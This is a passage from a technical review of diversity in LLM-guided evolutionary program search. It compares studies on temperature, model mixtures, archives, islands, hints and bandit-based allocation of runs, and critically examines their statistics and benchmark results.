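*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* covers the widest range, with eight temperatures from 0 to 1.3 and two Mistral models. One of its two tasks was to evolve programs that describe an oscillator. On this task, the correlation between more frequent small improvements and better final scores was 0.49 for one model and 0.32 for the other. With only eight temperatures per model, neither correlation differs reliably from zero, and neither measures whether temperature affected diversity.

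*Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) evolves two pools of programs, a cold one at temperature 0.7 and a hot one at 1.0, and exchanges programs between them. The hot pool also selects parents less strictly. One baseline runs two separate pools, both at 0.7, so it differs from the full system in more than temperature, and comparing the two can't isolate temperature's effect.

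That system also restricts sampling with a setting called top-p, which limits the model to the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. In the packing example, the cold pool's setting of 0.8 would leave only the token that begins best fit. The hot pool's setting of 0.95 would also allow the renamed version but still exclude "if", so the hot pool couldn't produce the idea that begins with "if" despite its higher temperature.

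### A three-part test on three kinds of task

Ran and colleagues tested both temperature and model mixtures, and measured diversity. They studied GPU kernels, molecules and networks, but only the kernels are programs.

The goal of the molecule task is to find a structure that scores well on five properties, such as resemblance to known drugs and ease of synthesis. Each property adds at most 1 to the score, so the total cannot exceed 5. The goal of the network task is to choose five people in a residence hall whose average state in a simulation stays close to the average of all 217 residents.

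The test for collapse described earlier for kernels also applies to the other tasks. A plateau must begin with at least 30% of the budget left, and the table gives the limits for the other two conditions. The narrowness limits are effective numbers.

| Task | Evaluations per run | Large gap | Narrow search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU kernels | 200 | At least twice the expert kernel's running time | At most 2 approaches among the 10 fastest kernels |
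| Molecules | 5,000 | Best score below 4.3, when 4.699 is possible | At most 3 core structures among the 50 best molecules |
| Residence hall | 10,850 | At least twice the error of the published solution | At most about 32 people among the 50 best groups |

A run counts as strong support if it meets all three conditions, and usually as limited support if it has a large gap but meets only one of the other two.

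Most of the runs used ExLLM, an evolutionary search that keeps a written summary of its experience. Ran and colleagues tested it with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and with the older GPT-4o on some tasks. They also tested ReEvo, MCCE and PiEvo. MCCE combines several language models and trains one of them during the search. PiEvo keeps a list of design principles and revises it when results differ from its predictions.

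| Task | Runs | Strong support | Limited support | Collapse not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU kernels | 96 | 53 | 18 | 25 |
| Molecules | 40 | 23 | 13 | 4 |
| Residence hall | 25 | 13 | 6 | 6 |
| All | 161 | 89 | 37 | 35 |

Overall, 78.3% of the runs showed some support for collapse, and 55.3% showed strong support. The 55.3% figure is the better evidence, because a run can show limited support without a narrow search. On the residence-hall task, for example, four of Qwen's five runs showed limited support even though their best groups still drew on a wide range of people.

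The share also depends on the thresholds. Of the 82 ExLLM kernel runs, 49 showed strong support under the standard rule. That number rises to 55 if the rule requires only 20% of the budget to remain at the plateau, and falls to 36 if it requires 50%. Another 28 kernel runs, all with GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash, aren't in the table because they produced too few working programs to judge.

### Different candidates, one idea

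Kernels with varied code can all use the same computational approach, as the text distances between them showed. Varied code wasn't a sign of success either, since Claude Sonnet 5's code varied the least, yet it wrote the fastest kernels on all four tasks.

Different molecules can also be variations on a single idea. With GPT-4o, 83% of the proposals were new, compared with 12% to 34% for the four newer models. Yet in every GPT-4o run, the ten best molecules shared one core structure.

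Counting structures can also fail to reveal a collapse. PiEvo's 50 best molecules had an effective number of about 31 core structures. In one run, however, about 90% of the last 1,000 proposals followed a single strategy of building molecules around a large ring. The best score in that run was only 3.90. Poor results did little to make PiEvo change strategy, because results that match its predictions don't trigger a revision.

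A second control task, alongside the RMSNorm kernel, shows that narrowing can be harmless. The task is to choose four dolphins from a network of 62, which is small enough to check every possible group. All 25 runs ended with a narrow pool, but none counted as collapsed, because the average errors were within 5% of the optimum and one PiEvo run found the best group exactly.

### What happens after a weak first attempt

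Kernel searches mostly neglected ideas with weak first versions, as noted earlier. Ran and colleagues base this on 186 cases in which a new approach appeared during a run with one of the four main models:

| First kernel compared with the best so far | Cases | Later kernels with the same approach (median) | Never tried again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 73 | 59 | 3% |
| Up to twice as slow | 69 | 5 | 23% |
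| More than twice as slow | 44 | 1 | 36% |

The pattern persisted among approaches that appeared with at least 50 attempts left, so late arrival doesn't explain it.

An approach that started slow could still succeed, though. The expert's approach appeared as a new option 18 times, and in 16 of those cases its first kernel was slower than the best so far. In nine of those 16, the approach later produced the fastest kernel of the run.

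Claude Sonnet 5 produced 16 of the 18 appearances, and DeepSeek produced the other two. GPT-5.4 and Qwen never switched to the expert's approach in their 40 runs. An archive that protected new, low-scoring programs could not have helped, because these two models never proposed the approach as an alternative.

### Five remedies tested on molecules

Ran and colleagues then tested five ways of adding variety, but only on molecules. The first raised the temperature to 1.3 for the three models that allow it. The second had the model write a tenth of its proposals without using parents. The third gave the model access to web searches of literature and databases, and the fourth combined proposals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The fifth was MCCE. The table's last column gives the number of runs with strong support for collapse, with limited support, and with collapse not established.

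| Version | Runs | Average best score | New proposals | Core structures at the end (effective number) | Strong / limited / not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified ExLLM | 20 | 4.028 | 27% | 1.9 | 16 / 3 / 1 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 15 | 4.086 | 40% | 1.8 | 8 / 3 / 4 |
| Some proposals without parents | 20 | 4.048 | 26% | 2.4 | 14 / 3 / 3 |
| Web search | 20 | 4.108 | 30% | 4.7 | 9 / 4 / 7 |
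| Two models | 5 | 4.165 | 64% | 1.3 | 4 / 0 / 1 |
| MCCE | 5 | 4.288 | 66% | 1.7 | 0 / 3 / 2 |

Of the 65 runs with a remedy, 35 showed strong support for collapse, 13 showed limited support, and 17 didn't establish it. In total, 73.8% showed at least some support, compared with 95% of the 20 unmodified ExLLM runs on molecules. By this comparison, the remedies reduced collapse but were far from preventing it. The rate among all 161 runs was 78.3%, but that is a less fair comparison because those runs include kernels and networks, on which nobody tried these remedies.

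They also rarely led to excellent molecules. Nine of the 65 runs with a remedy reached a score of 4.3, and four exceeded 4.6. None of the 20 unmodified runs reached 4.3, but if the remedies had no effect, all nine successes would still fall among the 65 runs by chance about 8% of the time.

The effect of temperature is clearest among the three models that ran at a temperature of 1.3. At that setting, the share of new proposals rose from 33% to 40%, but the effective number of core structures rose only from 1.6 to 1.8. The average best score rose from 4.045 to 4.086, mostly because of GPT-5.4, whose scores varied so much between runs that its gain could be due to chance. DeepSeek's score hardly changed, and Qwen's fell slightly.

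GPT-4o scored slightly higher on average alone (4.190) than together with Gemini (4.165). The pair did better than unmodified ExLLM with the four newer models, but this doesn't show that the mixture caused the improvement. MCCE had the best average, and none of its runs showed strong evidence of collapse. However, MCCE also trains a model during the search, so its results can't be credited to the mixture alone.

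All these remedies were active from the start, so the results show whether extra variety can prevent a collapse, not whether it can restore diversity after one. It is also uncertain how well the results carry over to programs, because replacing part of an algorithm is a different kind of change from replacing part of a molecule, and a program is easier to break.

### Telling the model about a better idea

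If a search collapses because the model's proposals never use the right principle, a hint describing that principle should help. Ran and colleagues tested such hints on molecules, networks and kernels. Hints are the only remedy in the study that they tested on programs (the kernels).

In the molecule experiments, the hint described a promising family of structures without naming a specific molecule. The researchers gave it either at the start or after 40% of the budget had been used.

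| Model | Score without hint | Hint after 40% | Hint from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.998 | 4.699 | 4.699 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.975 | 4.485 | 4.617 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.047 | 4.021 | 4.264 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.091 | 3.994 | 4.020 |

DeepSeek matched the best known score in every run with the hint, so its main problem was clearly a missing idea. Qwen did slightly worse with the same hint. On the residence-hall task, however, a hint cut Qwen's average error by 53%, more than for any other model, while Claude Sonnet 5 didn't improve on average. How well a model used hints therefore depended on the task.

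The kernel searches used three levels of hint. The weakest was a warning that searches tend to settle too early on one approach, with a request for a fundamentally different one. The second gave the expert's strategy, such as splitting stored data into chunks, processing them in parallel and merging the results. The third added an outline of the implementation. The next table compares each run with the same search without a hint. Runs within about 5% count as unchanged, and a speed-up below 1 means the hint made the final kernel slower on average.

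| When and what | Faster | Slower | Unchanged | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start: warning | 28 | 12 | 8 | 1.17 |
| From the start: strategy | 14 | 21 | 11 | 0.83 |
| From the start: strategy and outline | 20 | 15 | 11 | 1.07 |
| After narrowing: warning | 12 | 10 | 19 | 1.11 |
| After narrowing: strategy | 13 | 9 | 19 | 1.01 |
| After narrowing: strategy and outline | 16 | 8 | 17 | 0.99 |

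From the start of the search, the vague warning worked best, and naming the expert's strategy did more harm than good. A likely reason is that a model can adopt a good strategy and still implement it badly. Without hints, GPT-5.4's kernels took 22 to 38 times as long to run as the experts' on average, depending on the task, so the model may not be able to implement a better strategy well enough to benefit from it.

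The warning would also be the easiest hint to use in practice, because it doesn't require knowing the answer. But even an average speed-up of 1.17 is small compared with such gaps.

### Different models on different nodes

*DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) provides the best evidence for mixing models, using a search in which each model evolves its own archive. The search builds on Digital Red Queen (Kumar et al., 2026), a system for the programming game Core War, in which programs called warriors share a simulated memory and try to crash one another.

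Digital Red Queen uses one language model and a MAP-Elites archive. The archive sorts warriors by the share of memory they touch and by their code length multiplied by their average survival time. In 90% of the steps, the model changes a randomly chosen warrior from the archive, and in the rest it writes a new one. After each round, the best warrior becomes one of the opponents in later rounds, so warriors must keep improving to hold their position.

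DEI runs this process on four nodes, which use GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 respectively. The nodes work like islands that exchange only their champions. A champion becomes an opponent on the other nodes and also enters each of their archives where its cell is empty.

Donaghy and Rastogi compared the mixture with four copies of one model and with a single node. In the four-node setups, each node made 62 model calls per round, while the single node made 250, so the totals were almost the same. The next table gives the results after merging the four archives and keeping the best warrior for each cell. The quality-diversity score is the sum of the fitness of all warriors in the archive, so it rises when more cells are filled or when the programs in them are better.

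| Set-up | Cells filled | Quality-diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| One node | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four copies of one model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Four copies filled slightly fewer cells than one node, so splitting the search across several nodes didn't broaden it. Four different models filled many more. Their score was 54% higher than that of the copies, mostly because they filled 37% more cells, while the average fitness per filled cell was only about 12% higher. (A caption in the paper contradicts the table by giving the copies the highest final score.)

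The champions that nodes exchanged support the same conclusion. The next table shows how many of them filled an empty cell in the receiving node's archive. It also shows the share of human-written warriors not used in the search that each node's champion beat or tied at its peak.

| Model on the node | Empty cells filled: mixture / copies | Human warriors beaten or tied: mixture / copies / alone |
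|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% / 35% | 85.0% / 82.5% / 77.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 42% / 12% | 76.7% / 72.5% / 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45% / 9% | 76.7% / 70.0% / 65.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% / 14% | 70.0% / 53.8% / 65.0% |

For three of the models, champions from a mixed group of models were at least three times as likely to fill an empty cell as champions from a group of copies of the same model. This suggests that different models tend to write warriors that behave differently.

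The gains against human warriors are less certain. The mixture did best for every model, but most of its leads over the copies are no larger than the spread between runs. The lead is clearest for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the four models in the mixture. It may have benefited because the warriors it received from the other models were better, not just different.

The same problem affects the merged archives. A mixture can take the best warrior for each cell from whichever model wrote it, so a single strong model can raise the total. A test that separated diversity from strength would compare the mixture with four copies of its strongest model, but the published figures don't break down the copies by model. Donaghy and Rastogi therefore go too far in calling model diversity the key driver of the gain. Their result does support the narrower claim that different models cover more of this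 archive than copies of one model.

As in other archives, a filled cell doesn't necessarily represent a new design principle. Core War may also suit mixtures unusually well because varied opponents are useful there, whereas a packing program doesn't have to beat other packing programs.

### Rotating models within one search

A search can also switch between models without giving each its own archive. Mhapsekar and colleagues rotated among gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-Coder, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini in their search for cache policies. When the search stalls, the system excludes the model whose recent programs look most like established policies.

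The rotation of models had a novelty score of 0.55, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for each model alone. The score measures how far programs depart from published designs, based on a questionnaire that a language model answers using examples scored by people. Programs could therefore score well even if they all departed from those designs in the same way. The rule for excluding models also directly favours unfamiliar programs, so the higher score may not be due only to using several models.

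In one run, switching models after 265 iterations raised the best hit rate from 50.4% to 51.1%. This shows that a new model can restart a stalled search, but one run isn't enough to tell how often this happens or whether the old model would have found the same improvement a little later.

Other work mixed models for different reasons. AlphaEvolve paired a small and a large model from one family, partly to get more samples for its budget. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* mixed models to change how well a search refines its programs.

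## Does keeping candidates diverse lead to better programs?

Methods that keep candidates diverse sometimes lead to better programs, but none has helped reliably across models and tasks. In the largest controlled test so far, searches with elaborate archives and islands mostly did worse than a search that kept rewriting its best program. Simpler sources of variety, such as an occasional random parent or several separate runs, did better. The case for diversity is stronger when the goal is several different good answers.

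### Removing parts from a complete system

CodeEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, uses most of the methods described so far. Its islands form a ring and pass some of their top programs to their neighbours, each island has a MAP-Elites archive, and each prompt contains two or three inspiration programs. In *CODEEVOLVE*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) removed or replaced these parts one at a time to find out which ones matter. They ran each version three times with Qwen3-Coder-30B on the problem of packing 32 circles into a square to maximise the sum of their radii. The table shows which versions beat AlphaEvolve's published score of 2.93794.

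| Part | Beat AlphaEvolve | Fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | MAP-Elites, which did best with irregular cells | A list of limited size that admits a program only if it beats the worst member |
| Migration | Islands linked in a ring | Every island linked to every other; no migration |
| Prompt | Inspiration programs, with or without the parent's ancestors | The parent's ancestors but no inspiration programs |

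More migration was not always better. When every island could send programs to every other, the average score was only slightly higher than with no migration. Assumpção and colleagues attribute this to a loss of diversity, which is plausible because an early high-scoring program spreads faster when all islands are linked. However, they compared only the scores of these setups and not their diversity.

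The evidence is also weaker than it looks in the table. CodeEvolve's best packing beat AlphaEvolve's by less than 0.06%, while CodeEvolve's own runs differed by about 0.2%. In three representative runs, the complete system beat AlphaEvolve's score twice and fell short once. Even if a reduced version fell short in all three of its runs, the difference could be due to chance. If two of the six runs succeeded and the two versions were equally good, both successes would come from the complete system 20% of the time.

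CodeEvolve's default archive is unusual because its features are a program's running time and its score. Including the score directly protects weak programs. For example, a tight-fit draft that wastes 7% would get a different cell from best fit, which wastes 5.8%, because its score is worse. But such an archive doesn't distinguish ideas, so all its cells could hold versions of best fit.

Keeping weak programs doesn't quickly produce new records either. CodeEvolve has an exploration step, which picks a parent at random and rewrites the instructions, and a refinement step, which favours good parents and shows the model their ancestors. On the circle problem, exploration improved on 42% of parents from the weakest quarter and none from the strongest. Refinement improved on 74% of the weakest quarter and 13% of the strongest. A better version of a weak program is usually still weak, so it needs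 several more improvements before it can set a record.

### Thirty designs against a greedy search

Three runs are too few to separate a useful component from luck. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, ran a much larger test, with more than 3.1 million model outputs. They compared 30 search designs on 12 pairs of a model and a problem. The four models were Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, and each worked on three problems:

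- packing 26 circles into a square
- placing points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible (the Heilbronn problem)
- finding a non-negative function for which a certain ratio, computed from the function's convolution with itself, is as large as possible (an autocorrelation problem)

In the greedy baseline, the model writes several children of the best program so far at each step, and the best program overall becomes the next parent. Gupta and colleagues ran this baseline 100 times for each pair with a Qwen model and 30 times for each pair with a GPT-OSS model. They ran every other design five times per pair. Within a pair, all designs used the same number of model calls per run: 1,600 for the Qwen models, 320 for GPT-OSS-20B and 160 for GPT-OSS-120B.

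The test for a design on one pair compares its best score in five runs with the best score in five baseline runs drawn at random. The draw is repeated 100,000 times, and the *p*-value is the share of draws whose best score is at least as good as the design's. A *p*-value below 0.05 counts as a sign of improvement.

This test overstates significance when the baseline has only 30 runs. If a design's best run beats all 30, no draw from the baseline can match it, and the reported *p*-value is below 0.00001. But even if the design were no better than the baseline, one of its five runs would be the best of all 35 about 14% of the time (5/35). Many of the apparent successes with GPT-OSS models on the triangle problem are of this kind.

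A second test avoids the problem by combining all 12 pairs. It estimates how often a design's best scores beat those of randomly drawn baseline runs on at least seven of the 12. It then shuffles the runs between the design and the baseline to measure how often chance alone gives such a good result.

The highest-ranked design is the same as the greedy search, except that 20% of the time it takes a random earlier program as the parent. It won a majority of pairs in 91.4% of draws, with a *p*-value of 0.023. But among 30 designs, one will probably look good by luck. Gupta and colleagues therefore applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests. This raised it to 0.678, so no design was reliably better than the greedy search.

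Full OpenEvolve ranked last and won a majority in only 3.3% of draws. About 2% of shuffles did worse, so by this test alone the evidence against OpenEvolve is no stronger than the evidence for the top design. The next table gives a clearer comparison, using average scores for the three larger models (higher is better).

| Problem and model | Greedy | 20% random parents | Only random parents | OpenEvolve, one island | OpenEvolve, three or four islands |
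|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, Qwen3-4B | 0.850 | 0.885 | 0.772 | 0.703 | 0.740 |
| Circles, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.968 | 0.967 | 0.936 | 0.944 | 0.953 |
| Circles, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.963 | 0.962 | 0.940 | 0.953 | 0.959 |
| Triangle, Qwen3-4B | 0.321 | 0.359 | 0.111 | 0.589 | 0.116 |
| Triangle, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.830 | 0.922 | 0.776 | 0.652 | 0.892 |
| Triangle, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.774 | 0.833 | 0.700 | 0.754 | 0.694 |
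| Autocorrelation, Qwen3-4B | 0.946 | 0.944 | 0.934 | 0.912 | 0.913 |
| Autocorrelation, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.942 | 0.938 | 0.928 | 0.926 | 0.938 |
| Autocorrelation, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.927 | 0.931 | 0.922 | 0.918 | 0.918 |

Across 12 pairs, including those with Qwen2.5-3B, OpenEvolve's average was below the greedy search's on 11, both with one island and with several. Always choosing random parents also did worse than the greedy search on 11. With 20% random parents, the average was higher than the greedy search's on eight, which could easily be luck.

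The exceptions show that results depend heavily on the combination of problem and model. On the triangle problem with Qwen3-4B, OpenEvolve with one island scored almost twice as high as the greedy search, but with four islands it scored about a third as high.

### Why the full design often lost

Gupta and colleagues built up OpenEvolve in stages, which shows roughly where the losses arose. They began with a light design that usually took parents from the best programs and sometimes from the whole history. They then had the model write one child per step, which allows many more steps in a row. Next they added inspiration programs from a MAP-Elites grid, and finally several islands.

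Average scores fell on most pairs when the model wrote only one child per step. Part of that drop is probably not real, because for each pair the researchers had started from the light design that did best in five runs, and a design chosen that way has usually benefited from luck.

The next step, adding the grid and its inspiration programs, lowered the average on eight of the nine pairs with data for both versions, which luck of this sort can't explain. For example, the circle score fell from 0.824 to 0.703 with Qwen3-4B, and the triangle score fell from 0.918 to 0.652 with GPT-OSS-20B.

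The reason isn't clear from the scores. Extra programs make the prompt longer, which small models may handle poorly, and a program that is the best in its cell can still be poor overall. The circle-packing programs suggest another possible reason. Qwen3-4B mostly improved the layout, for instance by arranging the circles in staggered rows. GPT-OSS-20B more often chose the centres, used an optimisation method to find the best radii for them, and then searched for better centres. An archive of different layouts wouldn't lead Qwen3-4B to that method, just as varied code didn't move the kernel searches of Ran and colleagues away from their usual approach.

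Islands did not always lower scores. With all four models, OpenEvolve scored higher on average on circle packing when it used several islands instead of one. This agrees with CodeEvolve's results on a similar problem, though OpenEvolve with several islands still scored below the greedy search.

A more selective form of exploration also looked promising. Upper Confidence Bounds applied to Trees (UCT), a method from game-playing programs, picks the parent *x* with the highest value of

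*Q*(*x*) + *c* · √(ln(*N*ₚ + 1) / (1 + *N*ₓ)).

*Q*(*x*) is the best score among *x* and all its descendants, *N*ₓ is the number of times *x* has been a parent, *N*ₚ is the same count for the parent of *x*, and *c* sets the strength of exploration. A program with a low score therefore gets credit if one of its descendants scores well, and a bonus if the search has rarely used it as a parent. Some versions of this method ranked above the greedy search, but none of these advantages remained significant after the correction.

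OpenEvolve's losses are evidence against its particular combination of methods, not against diversity in general. Gupta and colleagues report that LEVI, which starts with deliberately different algorithms, also needed far fewer samples than OpenEvolve.

### Why the two studies disagree about MAP-Elites

In CodeEvolve, MAP-Elites looked essential. In the OpenEvolve tests, adding it along with inspiration programs usually made the results worse. Several differences could account for this:

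| | CodeEvolve | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 3 per version | 5 per design and pair, 30 or 100 for the baseline |
| Models | One, with 30 billion parameters | Four, with 3 to 120 billion |
| Problems | One | Three |
| Change tested | MAP-Elites replaces a list of top scorers | MAP-Elites and inspiration programs join a search that keeps its whole history |
| Success | Beating AlphaEvolve's score | Beating the greedy search |

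The number of runs matters most in deciding how much to trust each result. CodeEvolve's advantage might disappear over 30 runs, whereas OpenEvolve's losses appear with four models and on three problems.

The results may differ mainly because the studies tested different alternatives to a grid. CodeEvolve compared MAP-Elites with a list that drops its worst member whenever a better program arrives. This rule is very similar to the one that Corus and colleagues proved can eliminate one of two equally good solutions. The light designs in the other study never delete anything, so a weak program can still become a parent much later. Both results can therefore be right, since a grid may be better than deleting all weak programs but no better than keeping every program and occasionally choosing one at random.

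Differences in budget are a less convincing explanation. CodeEvolve's representative runs on the circle problem evaluated about 750 programs each, or 75 per island. OpenEvolve's islands got about 40 programs each with GPT-OSS-120B, 107 or fewer with GPT-OSS-20B, and 400 with the Qwen models. If small budgets were the main problem, OpenEvolve should have done best with the Qwen models, but it did not. All these budgets are far smaller than FunSearch's, so neither study shows whether archives help in a search with a million samples.

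The model may matter too. A small model may be unable to combine several programs in one prompt, while a model trained specially for code can. Running CodeEvolve's archive test with the models from the other study would show whether this is the reason.

### Moving the budget between separate runs

Separate runs protect diversity even more strictly than islands, because they never exchange programs, but a bad run uses as much of the budget as a good one. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) presents BaSE, a method that keeps ten greedy runs going and decides after every model call which run gets the next one.

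It treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. One solution, Thompson sampling, keeps an uncertain estimate of each run's value, draws a random number from each estimate, and gives the next call to the run with the highest draw. Promising runs get most of the calls, but a run with few calls so far can still draw the highest number because its estimate is uncertain.

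Xing and colleagues tested BaSE with three models on circle packing, the triangle problem, and a point problem. The goal of the point problem is to place 16 points so that the ratio of the largest distance between any two points to the smallest is as low as possible. Each method had 512 calls in total and ten repetitions. In the next table, a score of 1 matches the best published solution.

| Problem and model | One greedy run | OpenEvolve | CodeEvolve | Ten runs, random choice | Ten runs, Thompson sampling |
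|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, Qwen3-8B | 0.999 | 0.828 | 0.769 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Circles, Qwen3-14B | 0.980 | 0.858 | 0.877 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Circles, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.843 | 0.703 | 0.457 | 0.933 | 0.953 |
| Points, Qwen3-8B | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.841 | 0.970 | 0.960 |
| Points, Qwen3-14B | 0.982 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Points, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 0.638 | 0.232 | 0.904 | 0.863 |
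| Triangle, Qwen3-8B | 0.678 | 0.606 | 0.517 | 0.715 | 0.874 |
| Triangle, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.254 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.168 | 0.439 |
| Average | 0.817 | 0.698 | 0.586 | 0.835 | 0.886 |

The greedy search beat OpenEvolve in seven of eight cases, although both used the same prompt. This supports the findings of Gupta and colleagues with other models. The exception is the point problem with Qwen3-14B, the largest model tested, where both OpenEvolve and CodeEvolve beat the greedy search. Islands and archives may need a capable model, but one case isn't enough to establish that.

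CodeEvolve had the lowest average here. In its developers' own comparison, which used a larger model and more calls, it beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems. The ranking of these systems evidently depends on how they are tested.

Dividing the calls at random among ten runs raised the average from 0.817 to 0.835. Thompson sampling raised it further, to 0.886, but this further gain comes entirely from the triangle problem, where the results varied widely. On the other six rows, random division did slightly better on average.

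Xing and colleagues report that BaSE improves on the strongest island-based system by 12.3%. That figure uses the best of three bandit methods for each row, chosen after seeing the results. Thompson sampling alone improves on the best island-based system in each row by about 11%.

They suggest that several runs help when a model rarely proposes the right family of algorithms. If a single run has a 20% chance of starting with that family, the chance that at least one of ten runs does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. But with 50 runs, each one may get too few model calls to refine anything. In their tests, between five and 20 runs often worked best.

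Giving more of the budget to high-scoring runs also creates selection pressure, but among runs instead of programs. A run may stop getting calls just after it finds the right idea if its first version is weak, as happened to many slow first kernels. Xing and colleagues measured scores but not how many ideas the runs explored, so their results support using separate runs but don't prove that greater diversity caused the gain.

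Gupta and colleagues simulated a similar approach, with different designs in parallel, by drawing from runs they had already made. The best schedule started 12 runs and kept the best five after a quarter of their length, two after half and one after three quarters. Its total run length equals that of five full runs. Its average score was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five greedy runs and 84.54% for five full runs of different designs.

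Using different designs therefore helped very little by itself, and most of the gain came from dropping weak runs. Nearly two thirds of the total gain over the greedy search came from one pair, the triangle problem with Qwen2.5-3B. The comparison also leaves out starting 12 greedy runs and dropping the weak ones, which might do just as well.

Early scores are an imperfect guide to which runs to drop. After 10% of a run, their rank correlation with the final score ranged from 0 to 0.47 across the 12 pairs. Halfway through, it was above 0.70 for 11 of them.

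### Novel candidates and frequent small improvements

Another approach is to compare many searches and check whether those that produce more unusual candidates find better ones. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* did this with 15 models on eight tasks. Each model made two runs of 30 generations per task, producing about 72,000 candidates in total. In four of the tasks, the candidates are programs (formulas for two oscillators and rules for two sets of bin-packing problems). In the other four, they are travelling-salesman routes or instructions for a language model.

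The models differed in how much they gained from the search. On bin packing, eight models all scored 31.5 when they wrote rules without any search. After 30 generations, their scores ranged from 48.5 for Llama 3.2 1B to 92.0 for Mistral-24B. GPT-4o, a more expensive model, reached only 75.4.

To explain such differences, the researchers measured a candidate's novelty as its distance from the most similar earlier candidate. They also recorded how often a generation improved on the best score so far. The next table shows how well each measure alone predicted the final score. A coefficient of 0.45 means that a measure one standard deviation higher went with a final score 0.45 standard deviations higher.

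| Measure | Coefficient | *p*-value | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average novelty | −0.03 | 0.71 | 0.1% |
| Novelty at the start | −0.04 | 0.68 | 0.2% |
| Score without search | 0.32 | 0.02 | 10% |
| Share of generations with a new best score | 0.45 | below 0.001 | 20% |

Novelty had no detectable relation to the final score. The standard error was 0.073, so the true coefficient is probably between about −0.17 and 0.12. This range rules out a strong relation but not a weak one.

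Frequent small improvements did predict success, but part of this relation is almost automatic. All models started from the same candidates on each task, and the final score is the starting score plus all the improvements, so a run that never improves has both a low improvement rate and a low final score. The result is still informative because a few large jumps could have produced the same totals as many small steps, but the relation explains less than its coefficient suggests.

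In a separate analysis of single steps, models that made larger changes to the parent tended to finish with worse scores (coefficient −0.33). That coefficient shrank to −0.02 once the analysis also included how often a child beat its parents. Large changes therefore seem to do harm mainly because they less often produce a better child.

### Novelty in concentrated and scattered searches

Novelty was related to progress within a generation, depending on how widely the candidates were scattered. With all quantities in standard deviations, the estimated effect of novelty on the chance of a new best score was

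0.070 − 0.090 · *d*,

where *d* is the scatter of the candidates relative to the average. In a concentrated search, with *d* = −1, more novelty went with more improvements, and the effect was 0.16. In a scattered search, with *d* = 1, the effect was −0.02. For improvements in the following generation, the corresponding effects were 0.07 and −0.04.

Intuitively, an unusual way to set the thresholds may well improve tight-fit rules once the search has settled on them, but another unusual candidate has nothing good to build on if every candidate is already different.

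The measure of scatter is questionable, however. It gives each candidate a density *g*ᵢ, the sum of its similarities to all candidates in the generation, converts the densities to shares *q*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ/Σ*g*ₖ, and computes their entropy. If these sums run only over the generation itself, ten identical candidates get the maximum entropy, and so do ten candidates with nothing in common, because the densities within each group are equal. The formula would work better with a fixed set of reference points, but the published description doesn't mention one.

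### Mixing in a weaker model

These are correlations, so the researchers also intervened in the search. They started with a model whose programs often improved on their parents, then had a second model, whose programs did so less often, write a share of the candidates. The two models had similar scores without search. The pair was Mistral-24B and Llama 3.2 3B for bin packing, and Mistral-24B and Mistral-7B for routes between 60 cities.

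On both tasks, the final score fell steadily as the weaker model wrote more of the candidates. In a third test, with instructions for summarising dialogues, the decline was smaller and less consistent.

The experiment shows that adding a second model can do harm if that model is bad at improving programs. It can't isolate the effect of the extra variety because, as the researchers acknowledge, the two models also differ in other ways. In Donaghy and Rastogi's Core War experiments, a mixture of four models did better than copies of one model. Each model had its own archive, and all four could write competitive warriors. Mixing two models that are equally good at refinement but prefer different designs would test the effect of diversity more directly.

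### How much the novelty result counts against diversity

The result is good evidence against simply rewarding unusual output, but much weaker evidence against protecting different ideas, because the search gave new ideas little chance to develop.

The selection rule is the main reason. In the bin-packing runs, the population started with seven packing rules, and parents came from the top fifth, initially the best two. Once the population reached 40, only the top scorers survived. A novel but weak program therefore almost never became a parent, and in a full population it was soon removed. If novel programs score well only after several rounds of refinement, this search couldn't show it.

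The runs were also short, with 300 candidates each (30 generations of ten), while FunSearch drew about a million samples. A greedy strategy can perform best over the first 300 candidates and still get stuck later. Most improvements came in the early generations, so many runs may have been about to stall when they ended, and a different idea would be most useful once a run stalls.

All the models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, were old by the standards of late 2026. For weak models, novelty may mostly reflect a failure to build on the parent programs. A stronger model could write programs that are both unusual and good, which would change the relation between novelty and the final score.

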